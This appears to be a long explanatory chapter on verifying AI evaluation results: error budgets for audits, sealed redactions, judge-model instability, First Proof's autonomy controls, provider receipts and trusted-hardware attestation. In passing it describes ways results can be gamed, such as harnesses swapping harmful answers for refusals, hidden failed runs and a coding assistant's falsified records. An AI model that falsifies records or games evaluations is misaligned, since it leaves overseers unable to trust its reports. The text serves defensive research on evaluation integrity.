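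In two audits on real data, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals, none of 96 copies recovered the result. This doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, but it limits how likely it can be. If each copy succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all 96 fail with probability (1 − p)^96. The auditor looks for the value of p that makes this 1%:

(1 − p)^96 = 0.01

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468

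If a fresh copy's true success rate were higher than 4.68%, the chance of all 96 copies failing would be below 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 99% confidence that the rate is at most 4.68%. Such an audit can easily miss rare successes. If the true rate were 1%, all 96 copies would fail in 38% of audits.

The calculation is valid only if the auditor started no attempts other than these 96. Deleting one successful copy would turn a failed claim into a passed one. A lab could also repeat whole audits. If each audit had a 1% risk of error, a lab that ran 100 audits of claims that should fail could get about one false pass, and might publish only that one.

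The protocol therefore counts every started audit against an error budget that the lab fixes in advance, including audits that found a recovery or were never finished. Suppose a lab plans ten audits and accepts a total risk of 1% that this test gives a false pass in at least one of them, with 0.1% allotted to each. To show that the recovery rate is at most 5%, the lab then needs 135 failed recovery attempts in each audit, compared with 90 if it had planned only one audit. An abandoned audit also uses up its 0.1%, so the lab gains nothing by stopping early and starting again.

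A registered plan also makes later rule changes visible. In another audit, on data about beans, one of the 96 copies created an extra file, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. Ning and colleagues changed the rule after seeing the scores, and the claim passed under the new rule. They published both verdicts and labelled the pass exploratory.

### What an outside registry must supply

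Ning and colleagues ran all these audits themselves, and each pass carries a note that no formal certificate exists. For a certificate, they want an independent authority to do several things that a lab can't credibly do for itself:

- approve the question and check that the fresh copies get the same resources as the original agent;
- keep the hidden test, so that nobody sees the scores early;
- anchor the plan and the list of started runs before the work begins;
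- check afterwards where the records came from, and countersign the result.

Records from the model's provider can help reveal runs that the lab left off its list, because those runs would still appear in the provider's logs. The registry also needs to verify its users' identities, or a lab could register twenty plans under twenty names. It should publish abandoned plans along with completed ones. The computing may cost little by comparison, since one of the audits took 504 sessions with a model and cost about $61.

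No registry can detect a test that a developer runs privately on its own model and computers. If the registry holds the questions and releases them only when a run starts, the developer can't practise on them beforehand, though it can practise on similar ones. Customers and regulators can also ignore any unregistered result. These measures wouldn't prevent secret runs, but they would make the results much less useful to the developer.

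### Withholding under a seal

Openly withholding part of a record is often reasonable. Heron-2's 29 helpful answers may contain working instructions for something dangerous, so the evaluator has a good reason to publish only the 471 refusals. But if the evaluator simply leaves out the other 29, readers can't tell whether those answers existed or somebody will write them later.

A hash tree over the 500 salted answers helps here, as it does when the evaluator has to delete a customer's name. The evaluator publishes the refusals in full and only the digests of the other 29 answers, so readers can see how many are missing. Heron-2 scores 94.2% even if readers count every hidden answer as a failure, so the evaluator can't use the hidden answers to raise that score. If a government agency later obtains one of the 29 with its salt, it can check the answer against the root to confirm that nobody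 rewrote it in the meantime.

The evaluator needs to publish all 500 leaf digests or seal the total number of answers. Otherwise, it could give readers valid inclusion proofs for the 471 refusals without revealing that the tree has 29 more leaves. Anything it removed before building the tree leaves no digest. Readers also couldn't detect the 19 unpublished runs from the earlier example unless the evaluator put all 20 records into one tree.

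### Forty-one digests and a non-disclosure agreement

*A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, July 2026) relies heavily on sealed result files. It describes a commercial system from Schelpe's company, Corbenic AI, that stores checked solutions next to a small language model. Schelpe reports that the system answered 180 out of 180 new versions of problems it had already solved, without generating any text. The report leaves out the system's methods, design and settings. Schelpe promises SHA-256 digests, in the company's public code repository, for all 41 result files the report cites, but the files are available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

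Someone who signs can use the digests to check that the files they receive are the ones Schelpe hashed, and that other signatories got identical copies. Everyone else learns only that 41 files probably exist, because they can't tell from a digest whether a file supports the claim next to it. A signatory who found a problem might not be free to describe it.

The company also controls the repository, so the list of digests needs an anchor outside the company's control. Schelpe could have a free service timestamp the list within minutes.

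A more serious limit is that the public list covers only the files the report cites. An unfavourable run that the report omits would not be on the list, so matching all 41 digests would not show how many other runs there were. Even a reader with all 41 files would have trouble interpreting them without the methods. Schelpe offers a public test site where anyone can watch the system answer questions. For the behaviour it covers, this is better evidence than the digests, though the company controls the site.

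### When the developer can redact the report

Outside evaluators increasingly work inside AI companies, where they see confidential material. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These evaluators publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

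A seal would let readers check how the companies use these rights. Before handing over the draft, the evaluator could put its paragraphs into a hash tree, each with its own salt, then timestamp and publish the root. In the final version, a digest would replace each redacted paragraph. If the company removed three of 200 paragraphs, readers could see how many were missing and where they had been. They could also measure the delay by comparing the root's timestamp with the report's publication date. A regulator or court with the right to see the missing text could verify that it was the original.

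The number of redacted paragraphs is a crude measure of how narrow a redaction is, because one short paragraph may contain the main finding. For each redaction, the evaluator could add a sealed line that states the redaction's length, its general subject and the reason the company gave. If the company blacks out only a name, the evaluator should hash sentences or single words instead of paragraphs, so that readers don't lose the surrounding text.

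The company can also influence a report before it is written and hashed. It can keep a subject outside the agreed scope, and an evaluator who expects a passage to be redacted may never write it. When evaluators have weaker publication rights, the whole report may stay private. If their contract let them register every assessment when it starts and publish the report's digest when it ends, outsiders would at least know that the report exists.

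## Reproducibility and how it differs from provenance

A record can be unchanged, true and complete and still describe a result that nobody can reproduce. If a record shows that Heron-2 refused 471 of 500 harmful requests on one afternoon, someone who wants to use the model also needs to know whether it would do so again.

### Recomputing, rerunning and evaluating again

People use "reproducing a result" for three different activities:

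- Recomputing means working out the score again from the stored outputs. For Heron-2, the reader applies the grading rule to the 500 recorded answers and adds up the scores.
- Rerunning means putting the same 500 questions to the same model with the same settings, and grading the new answers.
- A new independent evaluation tests the same claim with other questions, another harness and other staff.

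A reader can recompute the total from a sealed record alone if the record contains the answers and the grading rule is a program. The result should match the recorded total exactly. If a language model graded the answers, the reader has to run that model again to regrade them, and it may give different grades.

Readers can recompute results only from the files the evaluator releases. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) publish data from which anyone can rebuild their figures offline with one command. They withhold the model providers' raw replies and publish only the digests of those files. To check how they turned the replies into the published data, a reader has to ask them for the originals.

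A rerun also needs the exact prompts and settings. Nineteen of Zhu and Zhang's early runs read their settings from files outside the run's folder, and those files later changed. Nobody can now repeat those runs exactly, so Zhu and Zhang treat the results as exploratory. Even a perfect record doesn't normally contain the model, so if the developer withdraws Heron-2, nobody else can rerun the test.

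A new evaluation needs only a clear account of what the old test measured, not the old record. If the two results disagree, the evaluators can use the record to compare questions and grading rules and find out why. They should expect some disagreement by chance. If Heron-2's true refusal rate is 94.2%, its scores on two fresh sets of 500 questions will differ by up to about 2.9 percentage points in 19 cases out of 20. A second evaluator who gets 96% has not contradicted the first, even though the model now passes.

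Digests can't show how close two runs are, so before a rerun the evaluator has to decide how large a difference it will accept.

### Identical requests, different rankings

Zhu and Zhang set out to test whether a language model can predict from a partly finished arithmetic solution that the answer will be correct. They did not get to test this, because their judge model failed the stability tests they had set in advance. Over two campaigns, their software logged 52,988 attempted requests, with a digest of each request and each reply. In the two decisive runs, every request got a reply, and the hashes and the providers' metadata were in order.

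In one of these runs, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, and the researchers ranked the solutions by those estimates. They repeated some of the requests in the same session and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They required a median correlation of 0.90 and got 0.400.

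In the other run, the judge ranked ten solutions. At least 24 hours later, the researchers sent 100 of these requests again, byte-for-byte identical. They required the same complete ranking in 99 cases and got it in 78.

The judge was more consistent than the figure of 0.400 suggests. When the researchers repeated a request, the judge's estimate typically moved by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so the judge gave them nearly equal estimates. The smallest gap between two neighbours in a ranking was typically about 3 × 10^-10, and a shift of 0.007 reorders such neighbours at random. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems created these near-ties. Rankings might be much more stable on a test with clearly better and worse answers.

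The next-day replays also differed mostly in small ways. Of the 22 changed rankings, 11 differed only by a swap of two adjacent solutions. The judge picked the same winner in 95 of the 100 replays, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the strictest measure beforehand and reported the failure. If they had chosen a measure after seeing the data, they could have reported an almost perfectly stable judge.

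Like a ranking, a pass mark can turn a small change into a different verdict. Suppose Heron-2 always refuses 451 of the questions, always helps with nine, and is equally likely to do either on the other 40. It will average 471 refusals, but about one rerun in seven will reach the pass mark of 475. An honest evaluator could therefore run the same test twice and seal a fail the first time and a pass the second.

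### Why the answers changed

Evaluators often try to make a model's output repeatable by turning off random word choice, so that the model always picks the word with the highest score. The scores can still vary because computers round decimals, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

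A provider's server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. If two words have almost equal scores, the rounding can decide which one the model picks. Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may change too.

A provider can also change what runs behind a fixed model name. An undated name may later point to a newer model. A dated name usually fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) but not the software and hardware that run it. Zhu and Zhang cite Anthropic's documentation, which warns that changes in these can cause "minor differences in observable behavior."

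To see whether an overnight change explained their result, they sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Rounds from the same day agreed on 80.5% of the rankings, and rounds from different days on 80.0%. A longer test over five days in August gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The same request could get different rankings in one afternoon, and waiting a day added almost no further variation, so an overnight change is an unlikely explanation.

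Switching providers didn't solve the problem either. Some providers return a fingerprint, a code meant to identify the version of the system that answered, and Zhu and Zhang checked whether it predicted stability:

| Provider | Same complete ranking, same day | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | One constant value |
| OpenAI | 85.0% | 19 different values in one day |
| Qwen | 77.5% | None |
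| Mistral | 74.0% | None |

Replies with the same fingerprint did not always give the same ranking. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but about one in eight of its rankings did. With OpenAI, replies that shared a fingerprint agreed slightly less often than replies with different fingerprints. The four models differ in ability, and the table doesn't show which one judges best.

An evaluator who runs the model on its own computer no longer shares the server with strangers. Zhu and Zhang tried this with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. They recorded a digest of the weights and used software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. With no other work on the machine, 98.7% of the rankings agreed, much better than any shared service but still short of 99%. When eight other streams of requests ran at the same time, agreement fell to 89.3%, about the level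 of the best shared service. Disagreement had risen 8.4-fold. (These figures leave out malformed replies. Counting those as disagreements gives 92.8% and 83.0%.)

Load alone can therefore cause this much instability, at least for one model on one machine. Customers can't see how a provider groups their requests, so it is unknown whether batching also caused the disagreement on the shared services.

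A less demanding remedy is to average the answers from several calls. In a simulation based on the measured instability, a ranking averaged over five calls came out identical when repeated 98% of the time, and one averaged over nine calls did so 99.9% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the number of calls in advance, because otherwise they could keep making calls until they got the result they wanted. Averaging also can't rank tied solutions. Zhu and Zhang used up to 748,000 calls when they simulated the test that had scored 0.400, and it failed in all 500 trials.

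### An error that repeats exactly

A result can also repeat exactly and still be wrong. Alpay and Başaran, whose record links printed hardware benchmarks to their measurements, planted a fault in two calculations on a graphics processor. The fault was identical on every run, so the difference between runs was exactly zero and the calculations would have passed any repeat test.

They caught it with an algebraic check, which compares the output with what the inputs require and needs no earlier run. One of the calculations sorts numbers into buckets and adds up each bucket. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and they belong in buckets A, B, A and B. The correct totals are 5 for A and 12 for B. The checker picks a random weight for each bucket, say 4 for A and 9 for B, and computes a weighted sum in two ways:

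From the inputs: 4 × 3 + 9 × 5 + 4 × 2 + 9 × 7 = 128

From the outputs: 4 × 5 + 9 × 12 = 128

If a faulty program always puts the 7 in bucket A, the totals are 12 and 5, and the outputs give 4 × 12 + 9 × 5 = 93. Rerunning the program repeats the mistake, and the check fails every time.

On the real processor, rounding leaves a small mismatch even when the calculation is correct. The planted fault raised the mismatch in the bucket calculation about 7,700-fold, from 1.03 × 10^-7 to 7.95 × 10^-4. In the other calculation, attention, which language models use to relate the words of a text to each other, the mismatch rose about 110-fold.

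The weights have to be unpredictable, because someone who knew they would be 4 and 9 could report false totals of 14 and 8, which also give 128. In a similar check on matrix multiplication, Alpay and Başaran showed that an attacker who knew the random numbers in advance could pass the check with a result that was wrong by half its size. A coordinated attack also succeeded against four machines whose outputs matched bit for bit, so agreement among them gave no protection. Alpay and Başaran's solution derives the random numbers from a hash of the claimed output, so the attacker has to settle on an output before learning how it will be tested.

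Language model evaluations rarely allow such an exact check, but they could have the same kind of fault. Suppose Heron-2's harness cuts off every answer after 50 words, and the model sometimes begins with a polite refusal and then helps anyway. In those cases the grader receives only the refusal. Rerunning the evaluation with that harness would repeat the error, and so would recomputing the score from the shortened answers. The evaluator could catch it by replacing the model with a script that gives known answers, including some that refuse and then help. An independent evaluation with a different harness might also catch it, which is a good reason to choose that over a rerun when there is money for only one.

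### What a rerun shows about the original run

Suppose Heron-2's developer promises to test the model before its release on 1 April, and publishes a record dated 14 March with 471 refusals. In June, an outside lab reruns the test and also gets 471. The matching result does not prove that the March test took place.

The matching rerun does not show that the developer ran the test in March as described. A rerun should give about 471 if the developer did, but it would also give about 471 if the March test had never happened, because Heron-2 would refuse the same questions in June whether or not anyone had asked them in March. The lab would get the same result if the developer had run the test in May and backdated the record, or if the developer's own staff had run it and put an independent evaluator's name on the result.

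A rerun can be better evidence than a seal of which model wrote the answers. A matching total, such as 471 out of 500, is weak evidence because many models could get the same score. A word-for-word match across 500 long answers would be strong evidence that the same model wrote both sets, but models running on shared servers seldom repeat their answers exactly. Even an exact match would not show who asked the questions, when, or how many times.

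Evidence of provenance does not show that a result is reproducible either. If officials from a regulator watched the whole test on 14 March and signed the record, that is good evidence that the run took place. But to conclude that a rerun would also give 471, a reader has to assume that chance played little part in the result and that nothing relevant has changed since. The 40 borderline questions are enough to undermine the first assumption. The second fails if the provider has changed its servers or, for an agent that browses the web, if a website has changed. A rerun that gives 476 is therefore only weak evidence that the officials signed a false record.

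Whether reproducibility or provenance matters more depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to use Heron-2 next year mostly needs to know how the model will behave, so it can rely on its own test and ignore the March record. Someone checking whether the developer kept its promise needs evidence of what happened in March, which rerunning the test cannot provide.

### Checking the proof and checking who wrote it

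This distinction came up publicly with *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten mathematical questions with encrypted answers. In February 2026, *First Proof* posed the questions, which came from its authors' unpublished research, and gave anyone about a week to try AI systems on them. It asked participants to share complete transcripts but did not require it.

Anyone with the expertise could check the submitted proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Checking them was slow, and experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that five of OpenAI's ten proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct. Together, the two companies at least partly solved up to eight problems, compared with three for publicly available models.

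It was much harder to tell how much of this was the AI's own work. The rules banned human mathematical help, but some submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues between people and models. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked, "How do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after feedback from experts, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training that week, so the proofs came from different versions of it. OpenAI included example prompts that "aim to simulate" these exchanges, so readers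 have a reconstruction rather than a log.

Google said that its system had worked with "absolutely no human intervention". Castelvecchi (2026) points out in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that nobody could independently check whether the systems in that round had received help. Even a sealed transcript could have left out a hint that a mathematician typed in another window.

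The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. For each of four AI systems, they started a fresh machine in their own cloud account, copied the system's code and ten new questions onto it, and let it run for up to 24 hours. Each system had one attempt per question, with no further human input. They then collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down. About 30 mathematicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten questions got at least one passing solution, and the best system solved six.

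In comparing the two batches, the organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "Not verified" in the first and "Near-guaranteed" in the second. "Near" seems right, because although the harnesses ran on the organisers' machines, the models ran on their providers' servers, where the organisers couldn't see what ran under a given name. Someone at a provider could in theory have intervened, but doing so unnoticed in the time available would have been difficult, and far more difficult than adding a hint in February.

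The organisers' control over the runs limited which models they could test. "If it is not a public model, then we need to run it," Abouzaid told Howlett in March, but companies rarely hand over their unreleased models. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems they could use. Google's Aletheia, which had done well in February, was therefore missing, which made the results less informative about the best AI of the day.

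Running the test also couldn't show where the mathematical ideas came from. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a similar result, and two of them didn't cite it. One copied parts almost line by line, including the labels in the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom, who tested models on open Erdős problems, say that a controlled benchmark removes doubts about human guidance but not about how much of a solution was already in the literature. The organisers know which system produced the proof of problem 2, but judging how much credit it deserves takes someone who knows the earlier paper.

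The project has kept this arrangement. For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) again tested each system without human input. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. The page for First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the logs, the harnesses' source code and the referees' reports, so others can examine the proofs and the runs.

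OpenAI's large release of mathematics that month was easier to check but harder to trace. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the release's 372 results come with a complete Lean proof, but only ten come with the prompts. For the other 362, a reader can't tell from the release what people told the model before it found the proof.

Reproducibility and provenance can therefore occur in any combination:

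| | Origin well attested | Origin not attested |
|---|---|---|
| Others can reproduce the result | Invented: an institute runs an open-weight model on its own computer, in front of witnesses who sign the record. Other labs rerun the test and get nearly the same score. | OpenAI's Lean proofs without prompts: anyone can check the theorems, but not how much human guidance the model had. |
| Others can't reproduce the result | First Proof's second batch: the organisers ran it themselves, but the solutions are now online, so nobody can repeat it as a test on unseen problems. | Invented: an anonymous screenshot shows Heron-2 giving dangerous instructions, and the developer has since withdrawn that version. |

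Where a case belongs in the table depends on which result is meant. Mathematicians can still check every proof from First Proof's second batch, but they can't use the same problems to measure again how many unseen problems a system solves, because a system with web access could now look up the answers. This kind of test works only once, so the organisers had to document it well while it ran.

### A hash trail in place of reruns

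Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that a good record might take the place of exact reruns when those are impossible. They discuss a tool that uses language models to draft hazard analyses, which list the ways a system such as an automatic brake could cause harm. The tool requests repeatable output from the model's provider, but the provider doesn't guarantee it, so they base their case for reproducibility on "a hash trail that proves what was sent and received".

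For every run, the tool writes a manifest with the tool's version, the model's name, the settings, and the digests of the tool's written rules and of the description of the system under analysis. For every call to the model, it logs the time and the lengths and digests of the prompt and the reply. By default, it doesn't log the texts, to limit how much sensitive data it stores.

Such a trail is useful when two runs disagree. If somebody changed the tool's rules between the runs, the digests will differ, which gives the reader a likely explanation. If the digests of the prompts match, a changed prompt did not cause the disagreement. Zhu and Zhang relied on this reasoning. Without digests of their requests, a sceptic could have blamed the changed rankings on a changed prompt.

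But "proves" is too strong, because the tool under review writes the trail. A falsified reply can have a valid digest, as in the coding assistant's false records that passed verification. Tetteh and colleagues ask who analyses the tool that does the analysing. If the only evidence about a run comes from the tool's own log, reviewers must again trust the tool's record of its own work.

Storing only digests weakens the trail further. A reader can rebuild a prompt from the tool's rules and inputs, hash it and compare the digests, but cannot recover the exact reply from the finished analysis. The digest of a reply is therefore useful only if somebody kept the text or the model produces exactly the same reply again, and the trail was supposed to make exact repetition unnecessary. The tool can log the full text, and an evaluator who wants outsiders to check the record should turn that option on.

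Even a flawless hash trail cannot show whether a finding will hold up when the experiment is rerun, and the paper contains a good example. In an early experiment, the tool analysed its own design and seemed to cover all eight of its safety principles for AI tools only when it ran under the strictest version of its written rules. Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the randomness turned down. The tool now covered six of the eight principles with no rules and three with the strictest ones. Over three repeats, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0. The team openly withdrew the finding.

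Their other results suggest that reruns can provide a meaningful measure of reproducibility even if no two analyses are identical. For three ordinary systems, including an automatic brake, they ran the tool with four models and three random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices. They counted how many unsafe actions the tool listed each time. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the standard deviation was at most 12% of the average.

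A hash trail can therefore partly replace evidence of origin, but it is a poor substitute for reruns. An evaluator of Heron-2 could run the test five times, seal all five records with the full text of every answer, and publish the lowest, highest and average totals. That would show how much the result varies, but the evaluator would still need evidence from someone else to show that the five runs took place as described.

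## Ways to attest where a result came from

Heron-2's settings file may name an independent lab as the tester, but anyone could have typed that. An attestation is a statement about such facts, signed by a party or device that the reader can identify. The evaluator, the company that runs the model, or a processor chip can sign one. A mathematical proof can replace some of these signatures. The methods differ mainly in whom the reader still has to trust, and those that require less trust tend to cost more.

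### Unsigned declarations

*Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) presents a program of the same name for running language models on one's own computer. Before it starts a model, the program compares the model file's size and SHA-256 digest with a manifest and stops if either differs. It can also save a record of the model, the software and the settings.

The program labels its check "integrity_only". A match shows that the file is the one listed in the manifest, but the model's name, source and licence are only what the manifest's author typed in. If someone listed the digest of Heron-1's file under the name Heron-2, Heron-1 would pass the check as Heron-2. Someone with access to the computer could also swap the file after the check and before the model loads. The program writes its own record of the run and doesn't sign it, so, as Fisa acknowledges, the record "does not prove execution to a third party".

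This only requires hashing the model file, and it prevents honest mistakes such as testing last month's version. But an outsider has to trust everyone who could have edited the manifest or the record.

### Signatures from the people who did the work

If the lab that ran the evaluation signs a statement containing the record's digest, the model's name and the date, the developer can't invent a test and attribute it to the lab. Signing takes less than a millisecond. The reader still has to trust that the lab is honest, that nobody has stolen its signing key and that it knows which model it tested.

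Often several organisations handle a result before it reaches the reader. Software companies have the same problem when they build a program in stages, and in-toto, a format that Torres-Arias and colleagues published in 2019, gives each stage its own signed statement. For Heron-2, the statements could look like this:

| Stage | Signer | Digests of what went in | Digests of what came out |
|---|---|---|---|
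| Release the model | Developer | | Model |
| Run the test | Test team | Model, questions | Answers |
| Grade the answers | Grading company | Answers, grading rule | Scores |

A separate signed plan lists the stages and who may sign each one. The reader checks the signatures against the plan, then checks that the second and third rows have the same digest of the answers. If someone replaced five answers on their way to the grading company, the two digests would differ. But the checks would still pass if the test team invented all 500 answers and signed them.

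SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a software build process protects such statements. At level 1 a statement exists, at level 2 the build service signs the statement, and at level 3 the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the code it is building. Evaluators could apply the level 3 rule by keeping the key that signs their records out of reach of the agent under test.

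A level 3 statement about the harness would also let readers find its exact source code. If that code is public, they can look for lines that replace every fifth harmful answer. They would still need evidence that this harness, not an altered copy, produced the record.

### Receipts from the model's provider

An honest evaluator can be wrong about which model it tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. These services appear in 187 research papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

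The researchers tested three of these services closely. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three. The researchers also checked 24 combinations of service and model with a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. Safety scores shifted in both directions, so a study that used such a service could make the named model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A fingerprint is only statistical evidence, and the other 14 services may be better or worse. Four of the 17 services have since closed.

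Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that providers sign a receipt for every answer:

1. The evaluator's software sends its request with a fresh random number.
2. The provider computes one digest of the request and another of the reply.
3. It signs both digests together with the random number, and adds the signed receipt to the reply as an extra field.
4. The evaluator's software recomputes both digests from what it sent and received, and checks the signature with the provider's public key.

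When a reply arrives in pieces, the provider puts them in a hash chain so the software detects missing or out-of-order pieces and replies that end early. Companies often route requests through intermediaries that add default settings. Each intermediary can sign its own receipt, which links the digest of the request it received to the digest of the one it passed on.

A reseller that secretly uses a cheaper model can't produce Google's signature, but it can sign with its own key, so the software has to check whose key signed the receipt. Receipts would also expose a harness that replaces harmful answers with false refusals, because the refusals would have no valid receipts. For the outside ledger, the researchers had to fetch the provider's copies of 708 calls within a day, whereas a receipt arrives with the answer.

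Receipts are quick to check. Guan's prototype took about half a millisecond to check a plain reply and about 1.5 milliseconds to check the most complicated kind, though it was tested on a single computer with a simulated provider.

A receipt does not show which weights produced the answer or whether the provider added hidden instructions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses receipts as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That objection is fair if readers suspect the provider, but the provider's receipt is still independent evidence when they suspect the evaluator or a reseller.

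### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer isolated by hardware so that even the computer's owner can't read or change its contents. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the digest. People elsewhere can then check which program is running before they send it anything secret.

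Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for evaluations in which the developer won't hand over the model and the auditor won't hand over the questions. A test of Heron-2 would go like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs the image's digest together with the new public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and the questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
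3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything. It then runs the test code on the model in a closed-off area, from which neither can alter the enclave's own software.
4. The test code returns a single result, such as 471 out of 500. The chip signs a statement with this result and the digests of the model, the test code and the questions.
5. The enclave sends the statement to a public log.

Nobody can raise the result to 475 after the chip has signed it. Nobody can present Heron-1's result as Heron-2's either, because the two models have different digests.

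The reader still needs to know what content each digest was computed from. If the test code contained the lines that replace every fifth harmful answer, the chip would sign a result of 476. Only the auditor and a regulator see the code in this design, so everyone else relies on them to read it properly. The computer's owner might also cut the enclave's connection before a bad result reaches the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude this from the attacks they defend against, but a registry that had numbered the run beforehand would show that a result was missing.

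For their prototype, they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in an enclave from Amazon's cloud service. The enclave could not use a graphics processor and had little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model without an enclave and the 16-bit version on a graphics processor. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

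| | Compressed model, enclave | Compressed model, same number of cores | Compressed model, twice as many cores | 16-bit model, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Compression probably accounts for most of the 7.5-point gap to the 16-bit model. The enclave probably didn't lower the score, since the compressed model did about as well without it, and chance could explain the differences among those three scores. Another enclave can sign a statement that the compressed copy came from the full model, but the copy's score may still differ from the original's. Anyone who publishes such a result should say which version of the model produced it.

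The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary processor cores and, by the paper's own prices, about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that compares the ordinary cores with the graphics processor. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would take 15 hours to generate 500 answers of 200 tokens each. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

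The reader has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. Physical attacks have broken some trusted hardware. An auditor can repeat the test on enclaves from two makers, so a forger would have to defeat both. But a flaw in either enclave could then leak the model and the questions.

### A commercial model and secret questions

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model supplied by Google, in an enclave with a graphics processor. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. An earlier pilot, run in 2024 by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

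Keeping questions secret protects a benchmark, because a developer that has seen them could train on them, even by accident. The developer's own code has to read the questions inside the enclave and could copy them out, so encryption alone is not enough. Both sides therefore review all the code before it runs. If a developer wants to hide part of its code, a program checks that the hidden lines call only approved functions, such as matrix arithmetic, that cannot send data anywhere.

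In the Gemini test, this check did not cover some proprietary functions in Google's software, which would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI, the nonprofit that carried out the evaluation, accepted the test with that gap. The chip's digest of the software was also harder to interpret than it should be. Outsiders can normally rebuild open software and check that they get the same digest, but nobody outside Google can do this for the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys.

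An enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so the enclave gives no assurance about the grades.

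The paper puts the overhead of trusted hardware at less than 5%, but it takes this figure from a 2023 post by the chip maker Nvidia and did not measure it in the pilot. If the figure is right, the overhead is now low enough for routine evaluations. The researchers found that legal agreements and code review had become a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

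A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as the root of a hash tree. For each answer, the developer then computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what follows from the answer. In 2024, South and colleagues proposed using such proofs for evaluations, so that a developer could prove a model's score while keeping the model secret.

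The proofs rest on random checks, like the one that caught a faulty program adding numbers to the wrong bucket. A common method is the sumcheck, which a small example can show. Suppose a developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The formula

g(x, y) = 3 + 2x − y + 3xy

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The reader can check the sum without adding them:

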